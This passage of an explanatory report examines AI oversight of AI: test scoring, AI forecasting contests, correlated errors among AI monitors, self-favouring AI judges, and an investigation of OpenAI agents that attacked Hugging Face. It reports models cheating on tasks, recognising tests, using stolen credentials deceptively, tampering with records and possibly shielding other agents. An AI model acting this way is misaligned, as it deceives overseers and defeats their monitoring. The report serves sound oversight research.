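All this depended on people first naming the faults and building or choosing the tests. Chen and colleagues point out that a new or very rare fault may have no test, which leaves the agents nothing to improve. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that without good tests, automated research may contain errors that neither people nor agents notice.

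### Choices that tests can't settle

A test score also depends on what testers decide to count. In June 2026 METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on software tasks of different lengths to estimate its 50 per cent time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model can complete half the time, not how long the model can run.

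Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate changed enormously with how it treated such cases:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
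| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Suppose, for example, that a model tries ten 20-hour tasks, completes three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If testers count cheating as failure, the model succeeds on 30 per cent of the tasks, so its horizon is probably below 20 hours. If they count cheating as success, it succeeds on 70 per cent and its horizon is probably above 20 hours. If they discard the four tasks on which it cheated, it succeeds on three of six, and its horizon is about 20 hours.

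An AI judge can help find the cheating, but it can't decide which of these numbers the testers should use. Someone deciding whether to trust Sol with a long job has good reason to count cheating as failure. But the resulting number may be too low for someone worried about what Sol could do if it tried, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly. METR called none of the three results robust. It relied on other test scores and the general trend to judge that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models and wouldn't fully automate AI research.

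People also still have to think of what to test. Anthropic says that Petri works best with detailed human instructions, because the models of 2025 were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from nothing. Models still had this weakness a year later. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published for METR in November, describes tests in which models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff judged none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Anthropic's test builder succeeded in 88 per cent of its runs, but researchers had told it which behaviour to test for. Deciding what is worth testing therefore seems to be harder than building the test.

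### Models that recognise tests

Newer AI models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and they may behave differently then, as drivers slow down for a speed camera. Test results may therefore reveal little about how the models behave elsewhere. Of the 16 models that Gupta and colleagues examined, only Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4 repeatedly remarked on being tested. METR also saw Sol reason about its evaluation environment. Both findings are based on what the models wrote, and a model might recognise a test without writing about it.

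Test results can change when a model recognises that it is being tested. One of Bloom's tests measured whether Sonnet 4.5 favoured itself when judging between options. When the researchers removed conversations that were unrealistic or invalid, or in which the model seemed to know it was being tested, the measured bias rose slightly, so those conversations had made the model look a little fairer than it was.

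When AI writes the tests, a model can more easily recognize that it is being tested. Anthropic compared the messages Petri's auditor wrote for its simulated users with messages from real people. Anthropic had told the auditor to write in lower case with uneven spelling and punctuation, but the word "curious" still appeared 233 times as often as in real messages, and "genuine" 183 times as often. The auditor also asked nearly six times as many questions per message. Some scenarios contained more obvious clues, such as messages dated 2024 in a test of a model whose training data extended past 2024.

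AI can remove some of these clues too. A second model can reject unrealistic messages before the target sees them, though Anthropic expected this to help only moderately. Models can also quickly write new scenarios when old ones have become public and entered training data. But the new scenarios can end up in training data as well, and Gupta and colleagues warn that training on them could make models more likely to recognize tests.

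Hand-written tests have the same problem, because a person inventing a hospital will also get details wrong. But people don't write with an AI model's habits, so it makes sense for them to write the users' messages in the few scenarios that matter most and leave the broad search to models. Testers could check whether this helps by running each scenario with human-written and model-written messages and counting how often the target's output mentions being in a test.

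METR found it reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, because a company that catches such behaviour would probably catch worse behaviour too. METR says it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. A model that behaves well and a model that hides its misbehaviour can produce the same test results. METR thinks telling them apart requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which outside testers don't usually get before a release.

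## Does guiding AI need AI forecasts?

Many decisions about AI concern models that don't exist yet, which even a perfect test can't describe. Lawmakers write rules that take effect years later, and companies plan safeguards for systems they haven't trained. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) notes that US federal agencies start preparing a budget 18 months before the fiscal year begins. They therefore have to guess what AI will be able to do long before they can spend the money.

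The work starts 30 months before the last day of that fiscal year. If the length of task that AI agents can finish doubles every six months, it will have grown 32-fold by then, or tenfold if it doubles every nine months. A planner who is wrong about the doubling time by those three months will therefore misjudge the length of task the agency has to plan for by a factor of about three.

Planners can also reduce how far ahead they need to forecast. Brookings describes the Technology Modernization Fund, which gives agencies more flexible funding for technology projects than the normal budget does. The fund has supported more than 60 projects, although critics complain about its paperwork. Lawmakers could also write a rule that takes effect when a model passes a certain test, whatever the date. But they would still have to foresee which test will matter, and regulators would need trained staff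 by the time a model passed it.

### Scoring a forecast

A probabilistic forecast states how likely an event is, such as an 80 per cent chance that a law will pass this year. If the law fails, the forecaster may still have been right about the odds, so researchers judge forecasters on many questions. A common measure is the Brier score:

(forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and researchers average them over all the questions.

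| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

The Brier score, where lower is better, gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Someone who believes an event is 70 per cent likely can expect a score of 0.21 if she says so (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49), but 0.30 if she claims to be certain it will happen.

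Luck strongly affects short forecasting contests. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites a calculation in which a forecaster with substantial random error beat a perfect one in 24 per cent of 50-question tournaments.

### How well people forecast AI

Some of the best evidence comes from a panel that regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records). In late 2025 it asked what the best AI score in 2026 would be on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert predicted 14 per cent for 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2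 scored 33 per cent. The institute says the correct answer for 2026 will be at least that high, so the median expert's forecast was less than half the true value.

The test had only 15 problems, though. The experts expected AI to solve about two, and GPT-5.2 solved five. According to a comment below the institute's post, earlier models had already solved three different problems between them, so only two of GPT-5.2's five were new. The experts were clearly too cautious, but a difference of three problems is weak evidence about how well they understand AI progress in general.

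The institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Other forecasts have done better. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast from a 2025 survey was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on public attention to AI.

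Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. He counts this as a failure. If an event happens, a 5 per cent forecast of it has a Brier score of 0.90, close to the worst possible.

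Alexander discussed such failures with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute and reports two possible explanations. The first is that AI's abilities tend to improve together, so what look like many separate mistakes may be one stretch of bad luck. The second is that the usual forecasting method may not suit AI. Good forecasters normally start with how often something has happened before and adjust a little for the present case. With AI, they might have done better by reasoning from a general principle such as scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. Replacing human forecasters with AI wouldn't obviously help, since AI forecasters made the same mistake.

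### How well AI forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. Its "dataset" questions come from regularly updated statistics, such as share prices or records of armed conflict. Its "market" questions come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. It searches for news, combines forecasts from several models and has another model review the reasoning.

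"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". Cassi's p-value was 0.41, so if the two sides were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 41 per cent of the time. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses statistics to extend the comparison to newer questions. It admits that this becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

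Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial reason to dispute the result, but it makes some fair points. Its *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human record stays fixed. In spring 2026, its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* put the Brier score on market questions at about 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI. It also noted that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on an early leaderboard in March, but three had fallen below them by April.

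Another weakness of the market questions is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, which is already a good forecast. The pseudonymous writer Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August scored worse than that price, and that none clearly beat it. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. A good score on these questions therefore doesn't show how well either would do without a market price, and few questions about future AI policy have a busy market.

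Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests that compare people and AI directly. In spring 2026, ten of its professional forecasters competed against a team of the ten best bots, which are AI forecasting programs. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* scores a yes-or-no question that resolves yes like this:

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ people's probability)

If the bots gave an event that happened a 60 per cent chance and the people gave it 80 per cent, the bots would score about −29. Over 99 questions they averaged −1.25, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the people's lead could be chance. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots had averaged −20.03. These averages mean that the bots used to give the true outcome roughly 18 per cent less probability than people did, and now give it about 1 per cent less.

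| Question type | Example from 2026 | Bots' score, Q2 2025 | Bots' score, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Will Anthropic be a designated supply-chain risk on 1 May? | −14.8 | −2.51 |
| Multiple choice | Where will March rank among the warmest on record? | −32.9 | −5.02 |
| Numeric | What will petrol cost on average in the US in April? | −23.2 | +3.47 |

Each question type has a small sample, with only nine multiple-choice questions in 2026. In a separate ranking of individuals, nine of the ten people beat every bot.

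The rules on help were much stricter for bots than for people. Metaculus' spring *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* contest required bots to forecast with "no human in the loop". Metaculus explained in 2024 that this stops developers from previewing a bot's forecasts on open questions and then adjusting the bot. But its general competition rules let people use AI tools if the final forecast is their own decision. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI startup Preseen, reports that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. These contests therefore compare AI with people who may have AI help, so they don't measure how well people forecast unaided.

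On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup forecasting contest for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. Entrants earned the most points by being closest to the truth for longest. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on his bot, which beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

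The Cup is weaker evidence than the headline suggests. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, it has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part, and people took the top two places in the previous Cup. The people who enter also aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. Still, together with the other contests, the Cup makes it hard to argue that AI forecasts are much worse than good human ones over a few months. AI forecasts are also far cheaper and faster. A superforecaster team can charge more than $10,000 and take a week, while the startup FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

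### The case for AI help with judgement

The research organisation Forethought wants people to use AI for more than forecasts. Its *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) proposes tools that would help people understand what is happening, such as forecasters and fact-checkers, and tools that would help them cooperate. For example, AI could search for a deal that two rival governments would both accept, or check that each was keeping to a treaty, without revealing either government's secrets to the other.

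The argument depends on timing. If AI can help design a dangerous virus 24 months from now, and AI that can detect such a virus arrives two months later, the world is exposed for those two months. Developing the detector three months sooner would remove the gap. Carlsmith's safety loop relies on a similar race between helpful and dangerous uses of AI. Forethought adds that a group can often speed up a helpful tool on its own, whereas delaying a dangerous one may require wide agreement. It concedes that tools for cooperation could also help a small group keep power, or help someone make a credible threat.

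Governments may be slow to use such tools. Vaintrob (2025) argues in *The AI Adoption Gap* that the US government was falling behind private companies in using AI. Private job advertisements were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI, and the Department of Defense accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of federal AI contracts. Vaintrob blames old computer systems, slow purchasing, a shortage of technical staff and officials who gain little from taking risks.

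If companies use AI to move faster and regulators don't, companies may take important actions that regulators neither understand nor supervise. Agencies can't fix this quickly, because they have to train staff and replace old systems. Vaintrob also warns that agencies that wait too long may rush to adopt AI during a crisis, with little testing.

A year later, Brookings found that 41 agencies had reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, 69 per cent more than in 2024, although five large agencies accounted for over half. More than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about how the agency was managing the risks. This suggests that the government can adopt AI quickly without managing its risks well.

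The number of ways an agency uses AI is also a poor measure of whether it can guide AI. An office can use AI to process benefit claims faster without understanding what next year's models will do. Vaintrob's argument supports having technical staff more than it supports using AI forecasts, since an agency without experts can't tell a good forecast from a bad one, whether a person or an AI made it.

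### What the contests leave out

Contest questions usually resolve within weeks or months. A government deciding on a safety rule may need to know whether it will still work in 2032, and nobody can score that forecast in time to help. Forecasts of rare events are even harder to judge. If a forecaster gives each of ten unrelated disasters a 5 per cent chance when the true chance is 20 per cent, there is an 11 per cent chance that none of them happens and her record looks excellent. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI startup Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement is still better than AI at forecasting years ahead. Good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this properly.

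Policymakers also need to know what would happen if they acted. Astral Codex Ten reports that about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if A happens, will B?") than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. Even a correct answer may mislead policymakers about the effects of acting. For example, countries that license AI developers could have more AI accidents than other countries simply because accidents lead governments to introduce licensing. A forecast of more accidents in those countries would be accurate, but it wouldn't mean that licensing causes them.

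The institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. This lets them test whether AI can separate cause from coincidence, but not whether it can predict how a real parliament or company would react.

A model may also be biased about its maker or about AI in general. This could affect its answer when someone asks whether a new rule would harm the company that trained it, or whether that company's next system will be safe. GPT-5 was lenient towards some OpenAI models when it served as a judge for Petri, which makes favouritism a reasonable worry, though judging behaviour isn't forecasting. Testers could look for favouritism by comparing a model's errors on questions about its maker with its errors on questions about rivals. Vaintrob also warns that officials might unknowingly rely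 on AI that someone has shaped to advance an agenda.

Using models from several companies would help prevent forecasts that favor one company, but not a mistake that all the models share. If they all underestimate AI progress, their agreement will make the mistake look more convincing. Alexander asked the institute's experts whether a model could correct for this by answering as if AI progress will be rapid. They said it would raise its estimates on every question about AI without working out what rapid progress would imply.

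Better forecasts won't settle disagreements about values either, just as an estimate of waiting times couldn't settle how to allocate the hospital beds. Sometimes people don't need precise numbers to decide. For example, a licensing rule might make serious accidents less likely but delay a useful medical product by six months. If officials would accept that delay to cut the yearly risk by half a percentage point, they don't need to know whether the rule would actually cut it by one point or two.

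### What a human panel can still do

A government that didn't want to use AI could ask ten people for separate estimates and take the median, which limits the effect of one extreme answer. For example, five estimates of 10, 20, 25, 30 and 90 per cent have an average of 35 but a median of 25. Staff could use a spreadsheet to extend past trends and record each person's Brier score, a measure of forecast accuracy. The panel could also replace a question about the distant future with questions about the near future. It might ask each quarter how many hours of work AI agents can do without help, then use the answers to revise its longer-term forecasts.

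If forecasters keep underestimating AI, they can compare their old forecasts with what happened and raise the new ones accordingly. They have to be careful, because a correction that suits rapid progress will be too large if progress slows. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that experts and superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact within nine months, so people do change their minds, though perhaps too slowly.

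Cost is a smaller obstacle in guiding AI than in monitoring it, because guiding AI involves a limited number of large decisions, whereas Anthropic's agents made more than a billion small ones in a month. At $10,000 each, fifty forecasts a year would cost about $500,000, which a national government can easily afford. On this evidence, a government can guide AI without AI forecasts, although it will get fewer forecasts and wait longer for them.

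The disadvantage grows if officials need answers every day. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes a future in which people get forecasts as easily as they now search the web. No human panel could supply forecasts that easily. An agency could use AI for the many short-term questions, score the AI's accuracy itself, and have the panel make separate forecasts for the few decisions that would be hard to reverse. To learn how good the panel's unaided judgement is, the agency would have to record the panel's forecasts before any member saw the AI's.

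## Can AI overseers be trusted?

An agency can score an AI forecast once it knows what happened. It can seldom score an AI monitor this way, because people rarely reread the transcripts the monitor didn't flag. If they use the monitor because they can't check the AI agents' work themselves, it isn't obvious how they can check the monitor's. Another model could check it, but then they would need a reason to trust that model, and so on.

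This regress ends when people reach a checker they can check themselves. Hospital staff, for example, regularly check a blood analyser by running samples whose results they already know, even though they don't follow the chemistry inside it. An AI overseer may also be easier to check than the system it oversees, because it can be weaker, narrower, built differently or easier to test, though each of these advantages has limits.

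### Choosing a checker that people can check

A weaker model is less able to plan a deception, and people may have used it for a year without trouble, but it also understands less. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the key for grading other models. Graders underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they marked correct answers wrong on every question they had got wrong. A weak overseer may therefore reject good work as well as miss bad work, and the problem gets worse if a company keeps the same overseer while its other models improve.

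A narrow checker might look only for agents that use a password nobody gave them. It has little opportunity to do anything else, and people can learn what kinds of mistakes it makes. However, it won't detect an agent that does harm without using such a password.

People can test a checker by planting faults for it to find. If they plant 300 faults and it catches them all, they can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 per cent of faults like those. A checker that missed 1 per cent would catch all 300 only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). As with companies' synthetic attacks, the test gives little evidence about faults unlike the planted ones.

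A model's ability to spot faults also depends on how they are presented. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models judge whether actions in coding and tool-use tasks were correct or safe. The models missed more bad actions when those actions appeared earlier in the conversation as their own than when the same actions were shown in a new conversation. Merely telling a model that an action was its own didn't have this effect. Developers can reduce the bias by starting a new conversation for each check. But if they test a monitor on a fixed set of examples and then have it review its own work in the conversation that produced it, they will overestimate its reliability.

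### When two checkers miss the same things

Using a differently built model as the checker helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two checkers each miss 10 per cent of harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same action 1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). In general, the share that gets past both is

p² + r × p(1 − p)

Here p is the share that each checker misses, and r is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both checkers always miss the same actions. If r is 0.5, the two together miss 5.5 per cent (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09).

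| Correlation between errors | Share that both miss | Missed out of 1,000 harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | about 33 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 0.75 | 7.75% | about 78 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second checker still catches 45 of the 100 harmful actions that the first one misses, so it is worth having. But a company that assumed the two checkers' errors were independent would expect 10 harmful actions to get past both, when 55 actually would.

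Adding more AI checkers may help little if some harmful actions fool all of them. Suppose 5.3 per cent of harmful actions fool every checker, and each checker independently misses 5 per cent of the rest. Each checker misses about 10 per cent of all harmful actions, and two together miss about 5.5 per cent. A third would lower that to about 5.3 per cent, and a hundred more would barely change it.

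A monitor's mistakes can also overlap with those of the system it checks. If an agent wrongly classifies a command as safe, a monitor that makes the same error will approve it, even if the monitor is very good at catching other agents' mistakes.

### How alike are models' mistakes?

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. They used two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one from 71 models and one from 349:

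| Collection | Same wrong answer, if models guessed at random | Same wrong answer, measured |
|---|---|---|
| 71 models | 33% | 60% |
| 349 models | 13% | 42% |

Models were more likely to make the same mistakes if they shared a developer or basic design, or were similar in size. But models from different developers could also make the same mistakes. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for similarities in developer, design and size.

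These figures measure whether two models make the same mistake once both are wrong, not how often they are wrong together, so they aren't the correlation in the formula above. Random guessing is also a low bar for comparison, since people fall for tempting wrong answers too. And where the answer key is wrong, two models that are both right will seem to share a mistake.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from a measure that is closer to that correlation. It compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often they would be by chance:

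(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two checkers that are each right 90 per cent of the time would agree 82 per cent of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree 91 per cent of the time, which is halfway between 82 and 100, the measure is 0.5, and both are wrong in 5.5 per cent of cases. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probability that each model gives to each answer. They also found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable.

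They then had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for how accurate those models were. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but 67 per cent of those from Meta's larger Llama model. Llama had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test, scoring 51 per cent to the smaller Qwen model's 41 per cent.

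Voting among AI models also helps less when they make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. If 15 models were each right 80 per cent of the time and erred independently, a majority would be right more than 99 per cent of the time. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the majority often didn't.

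The same problem affects the AI forecasts that governments might use. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. It cites earlier research that puts the figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. If forecasters' errors are equally large and average out to zero, combining *n* forecasts leaves this share of one forecaster's squared error:

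r + (1 − r) ÷ n

Combining the judgments of three models with a correlation of 0.77 leaves about 85 per cent of the error, compared with about 47 per cent for three people with a correlation of 0.2. The comparison is rough because the human figure comes from different questions, and the models are now old. But it's still a good reason for an agency not to treat agreement among three models as three separate opinions.

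Differences between models can be useful. Goel and colleagues also trained strong models on answers from weaker ones. The strong models improved more on tasks where they differed more from their teachers, apparently because student and teacher each knew things the other didn't. A company choosing an overseer should therefore measure how much the overseer's mistakes overlap with those of the system it will oversee, because the company can't infer much from a difference in brand name.

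### Models that prefer their own answers

A judge that rates its own answers highly may be biased, or its answers may really be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) distinguishes these cases by comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with trusted scores for the same answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) makes a similar comparison for answers to medical questions, using a panel of other models. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the panel did. One judge was a Qwen model whose answers came first in fewer than 1 per cent of judgements, so the quality of its answers probably doesn't explain why it ranked them higher.

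The judges showed this bias even when they weren't told which model had written each answer, so hiding names won't remove it. A model may give higher ratings to answers that resemble what it would have written.

The bias varies between models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than quality justified, and that GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. Two older Claude models showed almost no bias towards themselves, and a small Llama model scored its own answers too low. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the bias was about as large as a score difference of 0.02, which is enough to matter in a close comparison but too small to hide an obviously bad answer.

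All this evidence comes from models judging answers, but an overseer of agents has to judge actions, often from a long record in which the agent explains its actions. An investigation in the summer of 2026 showed how well AI does this when the stakes are real.

### METR and Redwood's investigation

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company let three outside investigators examine what the agents had done: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their six days at OpenAI over three visits.

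The records included more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. One person spending a minute on each would need about 1,167 hours, or 29 working weeks, to read them. The records also included about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). If each transcript had only a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all.

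The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents. These mainly ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. About 5 per cent of the agents involved were Sol, and nearly all the rest ran an internal OpenAI model that the investigators couldn't use. The analysis used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. Much of it worked like this:

1. An ordinary text search picked out the transcripts of agents that had used the message board.
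2. Sol went through all the transcripts in twelve separate searches, each for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or helping other agents. It explained each example it found and rated its importance from 1 to 5.
3. Other Sol agents read the highest-rated examples and a random selection of the rest, looked up the context and wrote reports.
4. The investigators read reports and selected passages from the transcripts, and decided what to believe.

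AI had reduced several decades of reading to well over a thousand pages of reports, which were often hard to follow. The three investigators had six days and didn't have time to use much of what some of the searches produced.

The agents doing the analysis also made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the investigators didn't notice the omission for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thinks that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, and that other errors probably remain.

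The most worrying mistake was a misleading summary by a Sol agent. One of the attacking agents had used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made it sound harmless. The summary didn't make clear that this conduct was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had another agent review the case, it suggested that the summary might have made the conduct sound too serious, since other agents on the message board had approved it.

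The second opinion repeated the first one's mistake and added to it, as one would expect when two checkers' errors are strongly correlated. The investigators found that Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They saw no sign that either reviewer had meant to mislead them. But Sol had also chosen many of the examples they read, so they worried that their picture of the agents might be too charitable. It might also make the agents seem more impressive than they were.

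The investigators also couldn't rule out that Sol had lied. They noticed no lies, but weren't confident they would have. Sol had already cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was out of bounds, and reading about that cooperation might have made it more inclined to protect them.

### What the investigators could check

Some of the AI's work was easy to verify. To check whether they had nearly all the relevant transcripts, the investigators took 100 random messages and had an agent search for where each was written. It found the exact action for 93 and probably the right transcript for six more. A person could confirm an exact match by opening the transcript at that point. From this, METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts had written well over 95 per cent of the messages.

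An earlier version of this check showed how much an AI search can miss. On their second visit, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts. Their agent searched them for the writers of 15 messages about the attack and found three, while a more thorough search by OpenAI found six. The agent's poor search was still useful, because either result meant that most of the relevant activity was missing from the transcripts, and OpenAI then supplied a far more complete set.

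The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so AI agents built a method for estimating them. The investigators tested it by hiding about 139,000 known times one by one and estimating each from the others. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent were within five minutes. They then asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions, and the method did well on those too. METR warns, however, that the estimates could be wrong by hours where a transcript had few known times.

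People need to trust an AI overseer less when it points to a fault, which they can check, than when it reports finding none. A reader can check METR's claim that an agent attacked Hugging Face by looking at one passage, but the claim that no agent warned a human depends on Sol not having missed a warning in a vast amount of text. Sol's general search for deception missed that agents had tampered with parts of some records. It found the tampering, in at least 96 transcripts, when the investigators told it what to look for.

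### Could they have done it another way?

METR says that a similar investigation in the same time would have been "completely infeasible" without AI. Three people plainly could not have done it in six days without AI, but OpenAI could have allowed more people and more time. At $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues used for alignment researchers, spending one minute on each of the 70,000 messages and files would cost about $175,000. That is less than half the value of the computing credits, and 30 people could do the work in a week.

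They would probably need longer than a minute, because the messages were full of abbreviations and often made little sense without the transcripts. Reading all the transcripts by hand would have cost too much, but a larger team could have read every message and a good sample of transcripts, and compared them with Sol's reports. That would have given a much better idea of what Sol had left out.

Critics of the investigation asked why METR had relied on a participant in the attack, and whether it could have used Anthropic's Claude or an open-weight model instead. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and investigators could study its activations. METR's report doesn't say whether OpenAI would have allowed either option. OpenAI might reasonably object to sending confidential transcripts to a competitor, but it could have run an open-weight model on its own computers.

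Another company's model would have had less reason to side with Sol, but it would probably have made some of the same mistakes, because models make similar errors. It might have been most useful for rereading a few hundred passages that Sol had judged harmless. People could then have concentrated on the passages where the two models disagreed, and also checked some where they agreed, in case both were wrong.

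The investigation also depended on the agents' chains of thought, which were mostly readable. Future investigators may not have that advantage. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and other organisations about the information overseers use, including chains of thought and activations. It concludes that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless developers work to preserve them. If agents' reasoning becomes harder for people to read, investigators will have to depend even more on an AI model's explanation of it.

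### Should AI do alignment research?

The three investigators at least knew what a good account of the attack would look like. Some people doubt that anyone knows this about research into aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of such AI since the early 2000s, and the alignment researcher John Wentworth both criticise the plan of leaving this research to AI. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know* summarises their concern as "garbage-in, garbage-out". Put step by step, it runs:

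1. People want AI to solve alignment because they don't know how to solve it themselves.
2. They can therefore train AI only on research that looks good to them.
3. The AI learns to produce research that looks good to them, including their own mistakes.
4. They can't reliably tell this research from a real solution, so they may build a superintelligence that isn't safe.

People might avoid this problem if judging research is much easier than doing it. But the advantage may be small here, according to the same essay, which cites people's confusion in 2021 about the disagreements between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another leading alignment researcher. Readers had both men's arguments and still struggled to judge them.

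This argument holds even if AI has no bad intentions. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* reports Wentworth's view that disaster typically comes from "slop", meaning plausible but poor work, rather than from AI that schemes against people. He compares slop to AI-generated pictures of baby peacocks with tiny fanned tails. Real chicks look nothing like that, but someone who has never seen one wouldn't know. People can check the pictures against a real chick, but they can't examine a superintelligence before they have to know how to make one safe.

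*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that human reviewers may miss errors in research done by AI because AI makes different mistakes than people do. This could lead to a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong, even if no AI system has tried to sabotage it.

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, accepts that judging the research is a central problem but denies that it is equally hard everywhere. He distinguishes three kinds of research by how people judge them. Alignment research could include all three:

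| Kind of research | How people judge it | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | See whether a measurement improved | Making a model score better on a test of honesty |
| Normal science | Run experiments, test predictions, check proofs | Finding out whether an AI lie detector works on new models |
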